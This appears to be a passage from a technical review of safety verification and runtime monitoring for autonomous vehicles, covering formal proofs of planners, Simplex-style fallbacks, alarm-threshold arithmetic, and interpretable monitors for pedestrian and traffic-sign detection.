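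The remaining option is to enforce the proved property with a runtime check. In the lane-change example, the car would test whether g ≥ 6c before each lane change and stay in its lane if the test failed. The guarantee would then hold whether or not the network agrees with the tree. It would not require the tree at all, although the tree may have helped engineers find a property worth enforcing.

### Checking a planner's own code

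The transfer problem does not arise if engineers can analyse the driving function itself. König, Heinzemann and colleagues did this in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024) for a motorway behaviour planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. The planner was hand-written in C++, not a learned black box. A tool translated its lane-change logic, over 1,000 lines of code, into a formal model, and developers only had to label the planner's inputs and outputs in comments.

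The team connected this model to a traffic model with three straight lanes, which advanced in one-second steps. In each step, every other car could accelerate at any whole-number rate from −8 to 6 m/s², and could start or abandon a lane change. To keep the test fair, the traffic model always left the planner's car able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows, then searched for cases where the planner's car hit a car in front.

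It found two serious bugs:

- The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car pulled out and accelerated, the planner took the road to be clear and accelerated too, although a car further ahead was braking hard.
- The planner looked only one lane to the side. While it was waiting to move into the middle lane, a car from the far lane moved into the same space.

Both crashes also occurred when the team replayed the scenes in a simulator with the full driving software. König and colleagues admit that ordinary testing would have found these bugs too, but with considerably more effort.

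The bugs also show how the proof for the lane-change branch above could miss a fault. The proof covers only one gap and one closing speed, so it does not account for a car two lanes away. Adding more branches to the tree would not help if none of its inputs described that car. Engineers can find the fault only if they include the other traffic in the formulas.

Finding a bug took much less computing time than proving that there were none. A search limited to a fixed number of steps can find crashes but cannot prove their absence. It took about five minutes with five other cars and about 20 minutes with ten. An unlimited search can prove that there are no crashes, but the only one that finished with four other cars took 5.7 days. These times are for searches that ended in a counterexample. Some unlimited searches ran for weeks without finishing.

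The team wrote a simplified version of the planner for publication, fixed both bugs in it, and proved that the fixed version never causes such a crash in the model. They say it is unclear what a proof like this means for a real car. The model assumes perfect perception and control, and its one-second steps can hide events that happen between them. A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because engineers can replay it in the full software, as the team did, while a proof has no equivalent test.

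König and colleagues considered their method infeasible for deep neural networks at the time because it was too slow and numerically unstable. That excludes most of the planners for which a monitor would be useful.

### A proved rule for a neural driver

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found a way to apply a proof to a neural network without building a model that imitates it. They first proved a rule for safe driving, independently of the network. For this they used the theorem prover KeYmaera X and differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer program with continuous motion.

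The rule covers two cars in a single lane. When the controlled car is behind, the main requirement is that it could still stop in time if the car in front braked as hard as possible. If the controlled car holds its speed v₁ until its next decision, at most T seconds later, and the car in front travels at v₂, then

gap > v₁²/(2b₁) + v₁T − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here b₁ is the weakest braking the controlled car can count on, and b₂ is the hardest braking the other car can manage. The first two terms are the distance the controlled car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the other car travels before it stops. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that obeys the full rule never hits the other one, however long the trip, even if reaction time and braking force vary within their limits.

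A car travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 25 m/s, would reach it in 6 seconds if both kept a constant speed. The rule is much stricter. If both cars brake at 5 m/s², they need 90 and 62.5 metres to stop, so the gap must exceed 27.5 metres if the car behind reacts instantly. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 3 metres, which makes the 30-metre gap too short. With a one-second delay, the required gap is 57.5 metres.

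The ModelPlex method turns the proved rule into an arithmetic test on the controller's inputs and outputs. Engineers can run this test while the car drives and override any action that fails it. Before release, they can also use it to search the network for inputs that lead to a forbidden action. Prebet and colleagues did both with networks they had trained in highway-env, the driving simulator supplied with the case study.

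| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of input with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Search time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes when replayed, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when replayed, car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The team had tried to improve the second network by making emergency stops common in its training. It had no crashes in 1,000 ordinary test runs with a braking car in front, but the search still found thousands of situations in which it crashed. The two columns are not a fair comparison of the networks, because the second search allowed more cars on the road and assumed different brakes. The result is good evidence that a network can have no crashes in simulated tests and still have many faults, and finding those faults required no surrogate. However, the second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and the computation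 needed for the search grows exponentially with network size.

The runtime test was more useful for making the first network safe. With a braking car in front, this network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. When the test overrode the network's forbidden actions, there were no crashes. Every run began in a state from which the rule could still prevent a crash, so the results don't cover a car that is already too close.

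The simulator was partly to blame. Cars in it rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn how to respond. By default, the simulator's "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would receive a new target of 15 and speed up. The team replaced this setting for its own networks. A few crashes still occurred under full braking, which seemed to contradict the proof, but they disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in finer steps. Prebet and colleagues regard such mismatches between model and simulator as a general obstacle, since it is not always obvious which is wrong.

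A proved rule can still be hard to read. The stopping-distance test is fairly easy to follow because each term is a distance. Algorithms can also generate such runtime tests, known as shields. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these shields' decisions are often as hard to interpret as those of the learned systems they restrain, and that decision trees representing them grow too large to explain much in practice.

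### From weaknesses to monitors

Lukina proposes turning the weaknesses that extracted trees expose into a specification, a formal statement of what the controller must never do. This is a more modest use of the trees, and it doesn't require a proof about a tree to also hold for the controller it was extracted from. Engineers could then build a new controller that satisfies the specification by design, or a monitor that checks against it. She also proposes making safety a constraint in tree learning, because most research in that area, including her own, has aimed at accuracy instead.

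The repair in simplified Pong suggests how this could work in a car. The test that Bastani and colleagues put at the top of their tree is a small rule to take the safer action in a particular region. Engineers could put a similar rule in front of a driving network, after running the network in the situations the rule covers to check for the same fault. If the network doesn't have the fault, the rule would only cause needless interventions.

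The main weakness of this approach, as Lukina acknowledges, is that a monitor may not recognise a danger that its specification leaves out. For example, a specification based on the nearest car in each adjacent lane would miss the second bug in the Bosch and Cariad planner. She therefore wants engineers to inspect failures after release and update the specification, and she wants the monitor to adapt to the change.

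## How does a monitor decide, while driving, whether to accept an output?

A runtime monitor gives each output a score for danger and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the car acts on the output. If it is above, a fallback takes over or the car hands the decision to a person. Suppose a planner proposes a move into the left lane, and the verifier is a decision tree:

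1. The monitor receives the proposed path together with the scene, a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds.
2. It converts these into the quantities the tree uses. The car behind in the left lane is 24 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second.
3. The tree's tests lead to one of its endpoints. Of the 400 training scenes that reached this endpoint, 6 ended in a collision or near miss, so the score is 6/400, or 1.5%.
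4. The monitor compares the score with its threshold, here 1%, and raises an alarm.
5. The car rejects the path and stays in its lane.

These figures are invented, but *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a similar sequence for an aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it is off course. A monitor checks these estimates against written rules, typically once or ten times a second. One rule limits the estimated distance from the centre line. Another raises an alarm only if a large heading error lasts for about ten seconds, because the steering controller can correct brief errors. If the estimates break an important rule, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, which may calculate the aircraft's position from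 its earlier position, speed and direction, or may stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

### Simplex and the aviation standard

This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, comes from control engineering. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In a car with a monitored planner, the planner is the complex controller and the fallback is the safety controller. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

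Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use "run-time assurance" for the wider family of such designs. They point out that the safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This matters for neural networks, which developers may retrain often.

The main example is Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. Here the pilot is the "complex controller". In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

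The standards body ASTM International wrote this design into F3269, its standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, summarises the 2021 version. A safety monitor watches a complex function and switches to a recovery function if it detects a violation. The recovery function must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour. The standard also covers whether the monitor and the recovery functions together handle every critical task. It describes what a monitor must achieve without specifying how to build one.

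Assurance in this sense differs from interpretability. Engineers could gather strong evidence that a monitor works even if its code is hard to follow. A small decision tree that misses one unsafe plan in ten would be hard to call assured, however easy it is to follow. Interpretable monitoring takes its structure from run-time assurance and also requires that people can understand the verdict.

### Where to set the threshold

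The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an output is dangerous, C_miss the cost of accepting a dangerous output, and C_false the cost of rejecting a safe one. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of accepting = p × C_miss

expected cost of rejecting = (1 − p) × C_false

The monitor should raise an alarm when accepting costs more, which is when p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false. Solving for p gives

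alarm if p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless rejection, the monitor should reject any output whose probability of danger is above a threshold of 0.01. The monitor in the lane-change example was therefore right to reject a move that was 98.5% likely to be safe, since its probability of danger was 0.015.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the fallback. Needlessly staying in lane delays the car by a few seconds, whereas needlessly braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. If a needless rejection is weighted 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 10/109, or about 9%. A monitor with several possible responses may therefore need several thresholds.

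The rule only works if p is the real probability of danger on the road, and a verifier's raw score may be far from it. Dangerous scenes are rare, so developers may add extra ones to the training data. Suppose half the training scenes are unsafe, but only 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe on the road. If 90% of the training scenes that reach an endpoint are unsafe, then unsafe scenes are nine times as likely as safe ones to reach it. On the road, the odds of danger there are 9 × 1/9,999, which makes p about 0.09%, well below the 1% threshold. A monitor that used the raw 90% as p would reject many safe plans.

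### False alarms and delay

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A planner that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. The learned monitor that Cheng and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 5%. At 10 checks a second, that rate would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, though many would run together into longer alarms.

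Most alarms would also be false. If 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe, a million plans include 100 unsafe ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% catches 90 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%.

People may respond to false alarms by turning the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system for fighter jets, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The developers therefore had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where the sensor can be much more sensitive because a false alarm is a minor inconvenience and failing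 to detect a person is not. A needless emergency stop on a motorway seems more like a needless pull-up in a fighter jet than a lift door reopening for no reason.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by responding only after two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from one in a thousand images to one in a million, or about one every 28 hours. But two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause the second, so the real improvement is smaller.

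Waiting for a second alarm also takes time. In 100 milliseconds, a car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 3.6 metres at 130 km/h. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h. If the fallback can brake at 5 m/s², the car needs 19.3 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 100 milliseconds and accepts a plan to hold speed, the car travels 1.4 metres before the next check. If the monitor rejects the plan then, the fallback may need another 100 milliseconds, or 1.4 metres, to start. The monitor therefore has to reject the plan while the gap is still at least 19.3 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 22.1 metres.

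*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the same allowance into a programming framework for robots. At every check, the decision module works out whether any command from the main controller could take the robot out of its safe region within the next two check periods, and if so, the fallback takes over. The module doesn't need to estimate how likely or how serious a danger is, because it treats any danger the robot could reach in that time as unacceptable. The disadvantage is caution, since the module may reject a harmless command because a different one could have been dangerous, and longer check periods keep the robot further from obstacles. Similarly, in *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a later version for a widely used robot operating system, a drone kept further from the walls when the module looked further ahead along its planned route.

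Desai and colleagues tested their system in 104 hours of simulated drone flights. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer had not run the fallback in time. If the crashes are additional to the 109 avoided failures, the fallback ran too late after nearly one switch in four. The team had proved the design safe on the assumption that each program would run on schedule. They believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, could prevent such crashes.

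### When the verifier and the planner fail together

A monitor helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it checks. If 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses 10% of the unsafe ones, then 1 plan in 100,000 is both unsafe and accepted.

Now suppose the unsafe plans come from perception faults, and the verifier relies on the same perception. The detector misses a cyclist, and the planner's path goes through him. The verifier calculates its gaps from the same object list, so it finds nothing in the way and accepts the path. If the miss rate on such plans is 50%, 1 plan in 20,000 is unsafe and accepted, five times as many as before. Even if only a fifth of the unsafe plans have this cause, the overall miss rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, nearly double the original 10%. Interpretability does not help here, because the verifier's reason for accepting the path,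 "no object within 30 metres", is readable but false.

SOTER has this weakness too. Desai and colleagues assume that the software estimating the drone's state is accurate within known bounds. In their case study, all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and there was no wind. A car in traffic must detect most obstacles with the sensors and networks that may be at fault.

The verifier and planner may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. It no longer protects the system if an operating system failure also stops the decision module or safety controller. A variant called System-Level Simplex, which S3A describes, moves both onto a separate chip. This would protect a car against a crashed computer, but not against the missing cyclist if the chip received the same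 list of objects.

To detect the cyclist, the verifier needs information that does not come from the faulty detector, such as readings from a separate radar. The design by He and colleagues allows this by giving the monitor data from redundant sensors. A second source can also fail, and the monitor needs to recognise when it has. Auto GCAS, for example, does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground.

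### What makes a fallback safe?

When the monitor rejects a plan, the car has to switch to a fallback early enough for the fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no fallback can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The monitor has to switch before the car leaves the recoverable states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the switching rule is therefore only as good as the engineers' knowledge of which states are recoverable. The monitor interferes too often if they underestimate the range of these states and acts too late if they overestimate it.

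The obvious fallback for a ground vehicle is to stop. Hobbs and colleagues list coming to rest in a safe location as a suitable end state for cars, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle. The location matters because a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway can be hit from behind, and a model that leaves out following traffic would wrongly treat that stop as safe.

The alarm threshold should reflect the risks of the fallback. Suppose one needless hard stop in 50 causes a crash as harmful as a missed danger, 99 units. This adds 99/50, or about 2 units, to the average harm of a false alarm, which rises from 1 to about 3. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 2.9%. The threshold should also rise if the fallback often fails. If the fallback prevents only half of the accidents it should, a rejection prevents 49.5 units of harm on average instead of 99. With a false alarm still at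 1 unit, the threshold becomes 1/50.5, or about 2%.

Deciding when a fallback should not act can take a lot of work, as it did for Auto GCAS. The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. For example, the automatic recovery must not start during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. Similar rules might forbid a car to brake hard with a lorry close behind or to stop on a level crossing.

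Engineers disagree about whether they must prove the fallback safe in advance. The traditional Simplex approach requires this proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace it, so that even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Such a system always keeps a complete escape manoeuvre that it has already checked. Before a car started to change lanes, its monitor would need a checked way to finish or abandon the move. If the fallback later failed to find a new safe manoeuvre, the car would follow the stored one. The stored manoeuvre would have to rest on assumptions about what other road users might do in the meantime.

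The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the alarm stops, the car may switch back and forth between braking and accelerating. SOTER returns control only when the robot is far enough inside the safe region to stay there for at least two check periods under any command. In a test where the drone had to visit a series of points, it took 10 seconds with the main controller alone but sometimes hit obstacles, 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with the monitor switching between them. In the 104-hour test, the main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, so the drone kept most of its performance.

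Handing control to a person is too slow to be the first response. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that drivers of cars with level 3 automation, which lets them do other things, must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, no driver needs to be ready. In either case, the car needs an automatic fallback for at least the first few seconds.

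### SafeX: a monitor for every module

SafeX, the system the review proposes, extends this arrangement to the whole car by putting a monitor on every module. Its "explainable monitoring system" collects the monitors' feedback and answers users' questions about the car's behaviour. If a monitor reports that it cannot verify a black box's behaviour, an interpretable function in the same module can take over.

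Kuznietsov and colleagues compare this layering to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. They recommend independent layers, which are less likely to fail together. Independence would be hard to achieve in the first of the two versions they outline, in which perception, planning and control are all black boxes. The motion planner works from the detector's list of objects. If the decision tree that checks the planner uses the same list, errors in the list will affect both. The pedestrian check on the detector only partly solves this problem, because it examines objects the detector has reported, not those it has missed.

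The first version also has no verifier for the controller, only a surrogate. In the second version, the modules are themselves interpretable. For instance, the planner searches a tree of possible manoeuvres that a person can inspect. The outline of this version includes no separate verifiers.

SafeX is still an untested concept, and Kuznietsov and colleagues do not specify the alarm thresholds, the time allowed for each check, or what the car should do when monitors disagree. More monitors mean more false alarms. Three monitors, each with the 0.1% rate from the earlier example, would together raise up to 108 an hour. Their fallbacks may also conflict, for example if one is to brake and another is to steer around an obstacle. In SOTER on ROS, the programmers resolved such conflicts by ranking the monitors by hand, with collision avoidance first, staying inside the permitted area second and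 battery charge third. A car would need a similar ranking, but the order would be harder to fix in advance because whether braking or steering is safer depends on the surrounding traffic.

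## How have perception outputs been checked?

Researchers have checked perception outputs mainly by looking for the parts an object should have, comparing the image regions a network relied on with those it normally uses, and looking for faults in the sensor data. Perception needs its own monitors because a planner's monitor usually receives the finished list of objects but no image to check it against.

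Four of the 13 monitoring papers in the 2024 review concern perception. The pedestrian check deserves the closest look because its verifier is a separate network from the detector and was tested on two detectors.

### Checking a detection by its parts

Keser and colleagues check cars as well as pedestrians. For each box that the detector reports, their monitor goes through five steps:

1. It cuts the box out of the camera image and resizes the cut-out to a standard size.
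2. A filter turns the cut-out into a single-channel image of edges, without colour.
3. A network scores ten parts. Five belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg, hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door, licence plate).
4. A smaller network chooses a class from the ten scores alone.
5. If this class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm.

The part-scoring network is a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, and the classifier after it has three layers. They process only the boxes, not the whole image, and can process several boxes at once, so the check should add little to the detector's computing time. Keser and colleagues left real-time tests to future work, and Keser took up speed as an explicit aim in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*.

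The monitor needs only the image and the detector's boxes, so engineers can in principle attach it to any detector. A monitor that reads a detector's internal signals needs adapting each time developers update the detector, and Keser and colleagues consider this adaptation costly and error-prone.

### What the edge filter adds

Image networks tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape, and textures look different in fog or at dusk. The filter in step 2 keeps edges that stay much the same when the light changes. Its formula comes from a physical theory of how materials reflect light. Training adjusts one parameter, which sets the balance between fine detail and resistance to noise.

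Keser and colleagues trained two versions of the verifier, with and without the filter, on Broden, a collection of images with labelled object parts. They then damaged the test images with nine kinds of software effect, each at level 3 of 5, and measured how often each version chose the right class. These are the results for clean images and four of the effects:

| Test images | Person, no filter | Person, with filter | Car, no filter | Car, with filter |
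|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Changed brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |
| Shot noise (graininess) | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |

The filter lowers performance on people by about 2 percentage points on clean images and raises it by 50 in fog. It helps less with snow and noise, where the verifier still gets about a third of the people wrong.

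Without the filter, the figures for people lie between 33% and 35.3% for all nine effects, which is oddly uniform given that a change in brightness hides much less of a person than snow does. The unfiltered network may have responded to almost any altered image in the same way, which would make it a weak baseline.

Keser and colleagues conclude that the filtered verifier can still recognise the concepts in heavily damaged images. However, their test measured only the accuracy of the final class. "Person" was right about 85% of the time in fog, but the test did not check parts such as "leg" or "hand", whose scores need to be accurate if an engineer is to use them to understand an alarm.

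### Hallucinated people and cars

The team next used the monitor on YOLOv5, a widely used detector, with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. With no further training, the monitor had to find hallucinated objects, which Keser and colleagues define as boxes that do not overlap any labelled object of the same class.

The monitor found 4% of roughly 3,000 apparently hallucinated people and 12% of the hallucinated cars. Precision was between 20% and 23% for people and between 26% and 35% for cars. For people, that is about 120 correct alarms, so at 20% precision the monitor must have raised about 600 in total. The other 480 were for boxes that did overlap a labelled person.

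The faulty labels described earlier explain part of this poor result. The team found them even in a version of COCO that another group had corrected. If half of the 3,000 were real people without labels and all 120 correct alarms remained correct, recall would rise to 120/1,500, or 8%, which is still low.

The true figure could also be lower. The team describes inspecting only the cases that raised no alarm, but faulty labels can affect the alarms too. If a real person has no label and the monitor rejects the box around them, the test counts the monitor's mistake as a success. A fair correction would need a sample of both the cases that raised an alarm and those that didn't.

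Keser and colleagues suggest using the detector and monitor together to check labels. If both find a person where the dataset has no label for one, a human annotator should look again. This seems a good use for a weak monitor, because a false lead takes an annotator only a few seconds to check.

### What fine-tuning gained and what it may have cost

A box can also be wrong because it is in the wrong place. The usual measure is intersection over union:

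IoU = area that the detected and labelled boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

If a detected box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, it overlaps the true box by 0.8 of a box's area and the two together cover 1.2, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. This counts as an error at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. Keser and colleagues count both hallucinations and badly placed boxes as false positives.

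For this test they used the detector SqueezeDet and KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. They split it at random into halves of 3,731 images each, ran SqueezeDet on one half, labelled each of its boxes as a false positive or not, and trained the monitor further on these examples. This is fine-tuning. They measured the results on the other half, with an IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians:

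| | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 96% | 7% | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrians | 83% | 1% | 72% | 95% |

If 100 of SqueezeDet's 1,000 pedestrian detections are false, the original monitor catches one of the false ones. The fine-tuned monitor catches 95, but it also flags about 37 correct detections.

Fine-tuning makes the monitor less independent of the detector. The monitor has learned which mistakes SqueezeDet makes, and the next version of SqueezeDet may make others. Engineers would then have to label a new set of errors, and Keser and colleagues wanted to avoid this repeated labeling. The test also used the same detector and dataset as the fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on other roads or with other cameras.

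Fine-tuning may also have changed what the ten scores mean. The original training on Broden penalized wrong part scores as well as wrong classes. The new labels recorded only whether a box was a false positive, and Keser and colleagues mention no part labels for the KITTI images. Without part labels, the "leg" score could come to respond to a blurred outline or a small box instead of legs, if these happen to predict SqueezeDet's errors.

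Badly placed boxes make this more likely. A box that cuts off a pedestrian at the waist still contains a head, arms and hands, so even a strict check of body parts would classify its contents as a person. The verifier can flag the box only if the ten scores carry some information about its position. That information could be readable, for example if "head but no legs" came to mean that the box is too short. But a pedestrian behind a parked car also has a head and no visible legs, and KITTI's labels enclose only the visible part of an object, so a correct box can produce the same pattern. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that a cut-out alone is often not enough to decide whether a box is correct. They propose adding a margin around the box so that the cut-out also shows what is hiding the rest of the object.

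Body parts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in recall from 1% to 95%. Engineers could test this by freezing the part-scoring network and fine-tuning only the small classifier after it, so that the part scores keep whatever meaning they had. If recall stayed near 95%, the original concepts would be enough to explain the improvement. If it fell sharply, most of the gain would have come from information that the concept names do not describe. Keser and colleagues report neither this experiment nor the accuracy of the concepts after fine-tuning, so the reasons behind the best-performing version's outputs are less certain than those behind the other versions' outputs.

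### Objects the detector never reports

The pedestrian check examines only the parts of the image that the detector has boxed, so it cannot catch a cyclist the detector missed. The 95% recall applies only to false reports. Missed objects can be more dangerous. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle after its software failed to detect and track her correctly.

The same limit affects fairness. Keser and colleagues point out that a verifier that does not use colour cannot be biased by skin colour. But Kuznietsov and colleagues report, from earlier research, that detectors are more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. Even an unbiased verifier cannot correct these misses if it checks only the boxes the detector reports.

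A monitor needs information beyond the detector's final output to find objects the detector missed. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) uses the detector's own feature maps, which are grids of numbers inside the network that record how strongly each filter responds at each place in the image. The method keeps the strongest response at each place, discards those below a threshold, and outlines the areas that remain. In some images where the detector had reported no sign, one of these areas lay on the sign, so the internal layers had responded to it but the later layers had not turned that response into a detection.

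A person can follow these steps and inspect the outlined area, but cannot learn from them why the network responded there. The method also works only if the detector responded. If fog obscures the sign so much that no filter activates, the monitor finds nothing either.

Some monitors avoid this dependence by comparing a second sensor with the first. Keser and colleagues list several, including one by Khesbak that combines a depth camera with laser sensors and accepts an obstacle only if the two agree in a sequence of checks. Vivekanandan and colleagues look for false positives among 3D detections by testing whether several sensor streams are consistent.

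These monitors mostly confirm objects that a car has already reported, but a monitor can also look for objects the car has missed. If lidar measures something solid 12 metres ahead and the camera's object list is empty there, the monitor can raise an alarm. It would explain the alarm by giving the object's distance and size and noting that the list has no match. This is easier to read than a set of part scores and does not require a network to recognise the object. However, lidar adds to the cost of the car, and spray or exhaust fumes can cause false alarms because they can also reflect laser light.

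### Traffic signs: rules about colours, shapes and symbols

Traffic signs are easier to check by their parts than pedestrians are, because regulations fix how signs look. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020) uses a German dataset of 43 kinds of sign. Its network outputs a class and a list of attributes: the main and border colours, one of four shapes, the digits from 0 to 9, and 13 symbols such as a bicycle or a truck.

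Written rules connect attributes to classes. An attribute is necessary for a class if every sign of that class has it, as every sign for a limit of 80 has an 8. It is sufficient if only one class has it. The monitor uses the rules to list all the classes that the detected attributes support, and accepts the network's answer only if that answer is the one class on the list. Kronenberger and Haselhoff give three examples:

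- The network answers "speed limit 80". The attributes are a round shape, red and white, an 8 and a 0. They support only this class, so the monitor accepts the answer.
- The network gives the same answer for another image, but the attributes do not include an 8. They support no class, and the monitor rejects the answer.
- The network answers "bicycle lane". The attributes include a bicycle and also the symbol for an uneven road, so they support two classes. The monitor rejects the answer, although one of the two classes matches it.

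A simpler monitor would reject the network's low-confidence answers, but it would miss errors made with high confidence. The attribute rules can reject such errors, and they also give a reason an engineer can act on, such as "no 8 found".

The rules have to suit the signs in use. Kronenberger and Haselhoff treat a bicycle symbol as sufficient for their bicycle class. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) uses a set of signs with two relevant classes, "Cycle" and "Cyclist crossing", so a monitor would need the shape as well as the bicycle symbol to tell them apart. The same study found that its sign classifiers relied strongly on the pictogram and only sometimes on the border, and gained little from the shape. A separate score for shape could supply evidence that a classifier makes little use of. It would not help distinguish a speed limit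 of 30 from one of 80, because those signs differ only in a digit.

### How many sign errors did the rules catch?

Kronenberger and Haselhoff built five versions of their network with different connections between class and attributes. They report accuracy before and after rejection. The monitor's recall and precision follow from these figures by arithmetic. In the version with no connection, 92.34% of answers were right, so 10,000 signs produce 766 errors. The monitor rejected 15.05% of the answers, or 1,505. Of the 8,495 it accepted, 98.14% were right, which leaves 158 errors. It had therefore rejected 608 of the 766 errors, a recall of 79%, and 608 of its 1,505 rejections were justified, a precision of 40%. The same calculation gives, for all five:

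| Connection between class and attributes | Accuracy before | Rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 15.1% | 98.1% | 79% | 40% |
| Attributes depend on the class | 90.8% | 12.6% | 95.3% | 56% | 41% |
| Attributes depend on the class and on each other | 92.0% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 47% | 37% |
| Class depends on the attributes | 98.0% | 11.7% | 99.4% | 71% | 12% |
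| Class depends on the attributes, which depend on each other | 97.9% | 10.2% | 99.3% | 69% | 15% |

The monitor caught the smallest share of errors when the attributes depended on the class. In these versions, the part of the network that checks for an 8 receives the answer "speed limit 80" as an input, which may make it more likely to detect one. The explanation then tends to confirm the answer whether or not it is right, so a verifier should not receive the answer it has to check.

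Kronenberger and Haselhoff recommend the version in which the class depends on the attributes and the attributes are independent of each other. It let through about 57 errors in 10,000 signs, compared with 158 for the version without connections. But 88% of the answers it rejected were correct, and it rejected more than one sign in nine. The attributes alone may not explain the gain in basic accuracy from 92% to 98%, since Kronenberger and Haselhoff note that this network also had more parameters. All the tests used single images, but a car passing a sign captures many images of it and might need only one accepted answer, so the rejections could matter less on the road than in these tests.

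For every version, the reported attribute accuracy and the rejection rate add up to exactly 100%. For example, the version without connections has an attribute accuracy of 84.95% and a rejection rate of 15.05%. The two figures probably come from the same count. If so, "accuracy" here means that the attributes agreed with the class, and does not separately confirm that they matched the sign. This weakens the evidence about the explanations.

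This verifier is only partly readable. Anyone can follow its rules, unlike the three-layer classifier in the pedestrian check. But the class and the attributes both depend on features from the same convolutional layers. The network identifies colours after the second layer, shapes after the third, and digits and symbols after the fourth. If dirt on the lens corrupts the first layer's output, the class and the attributes can both be wrong.

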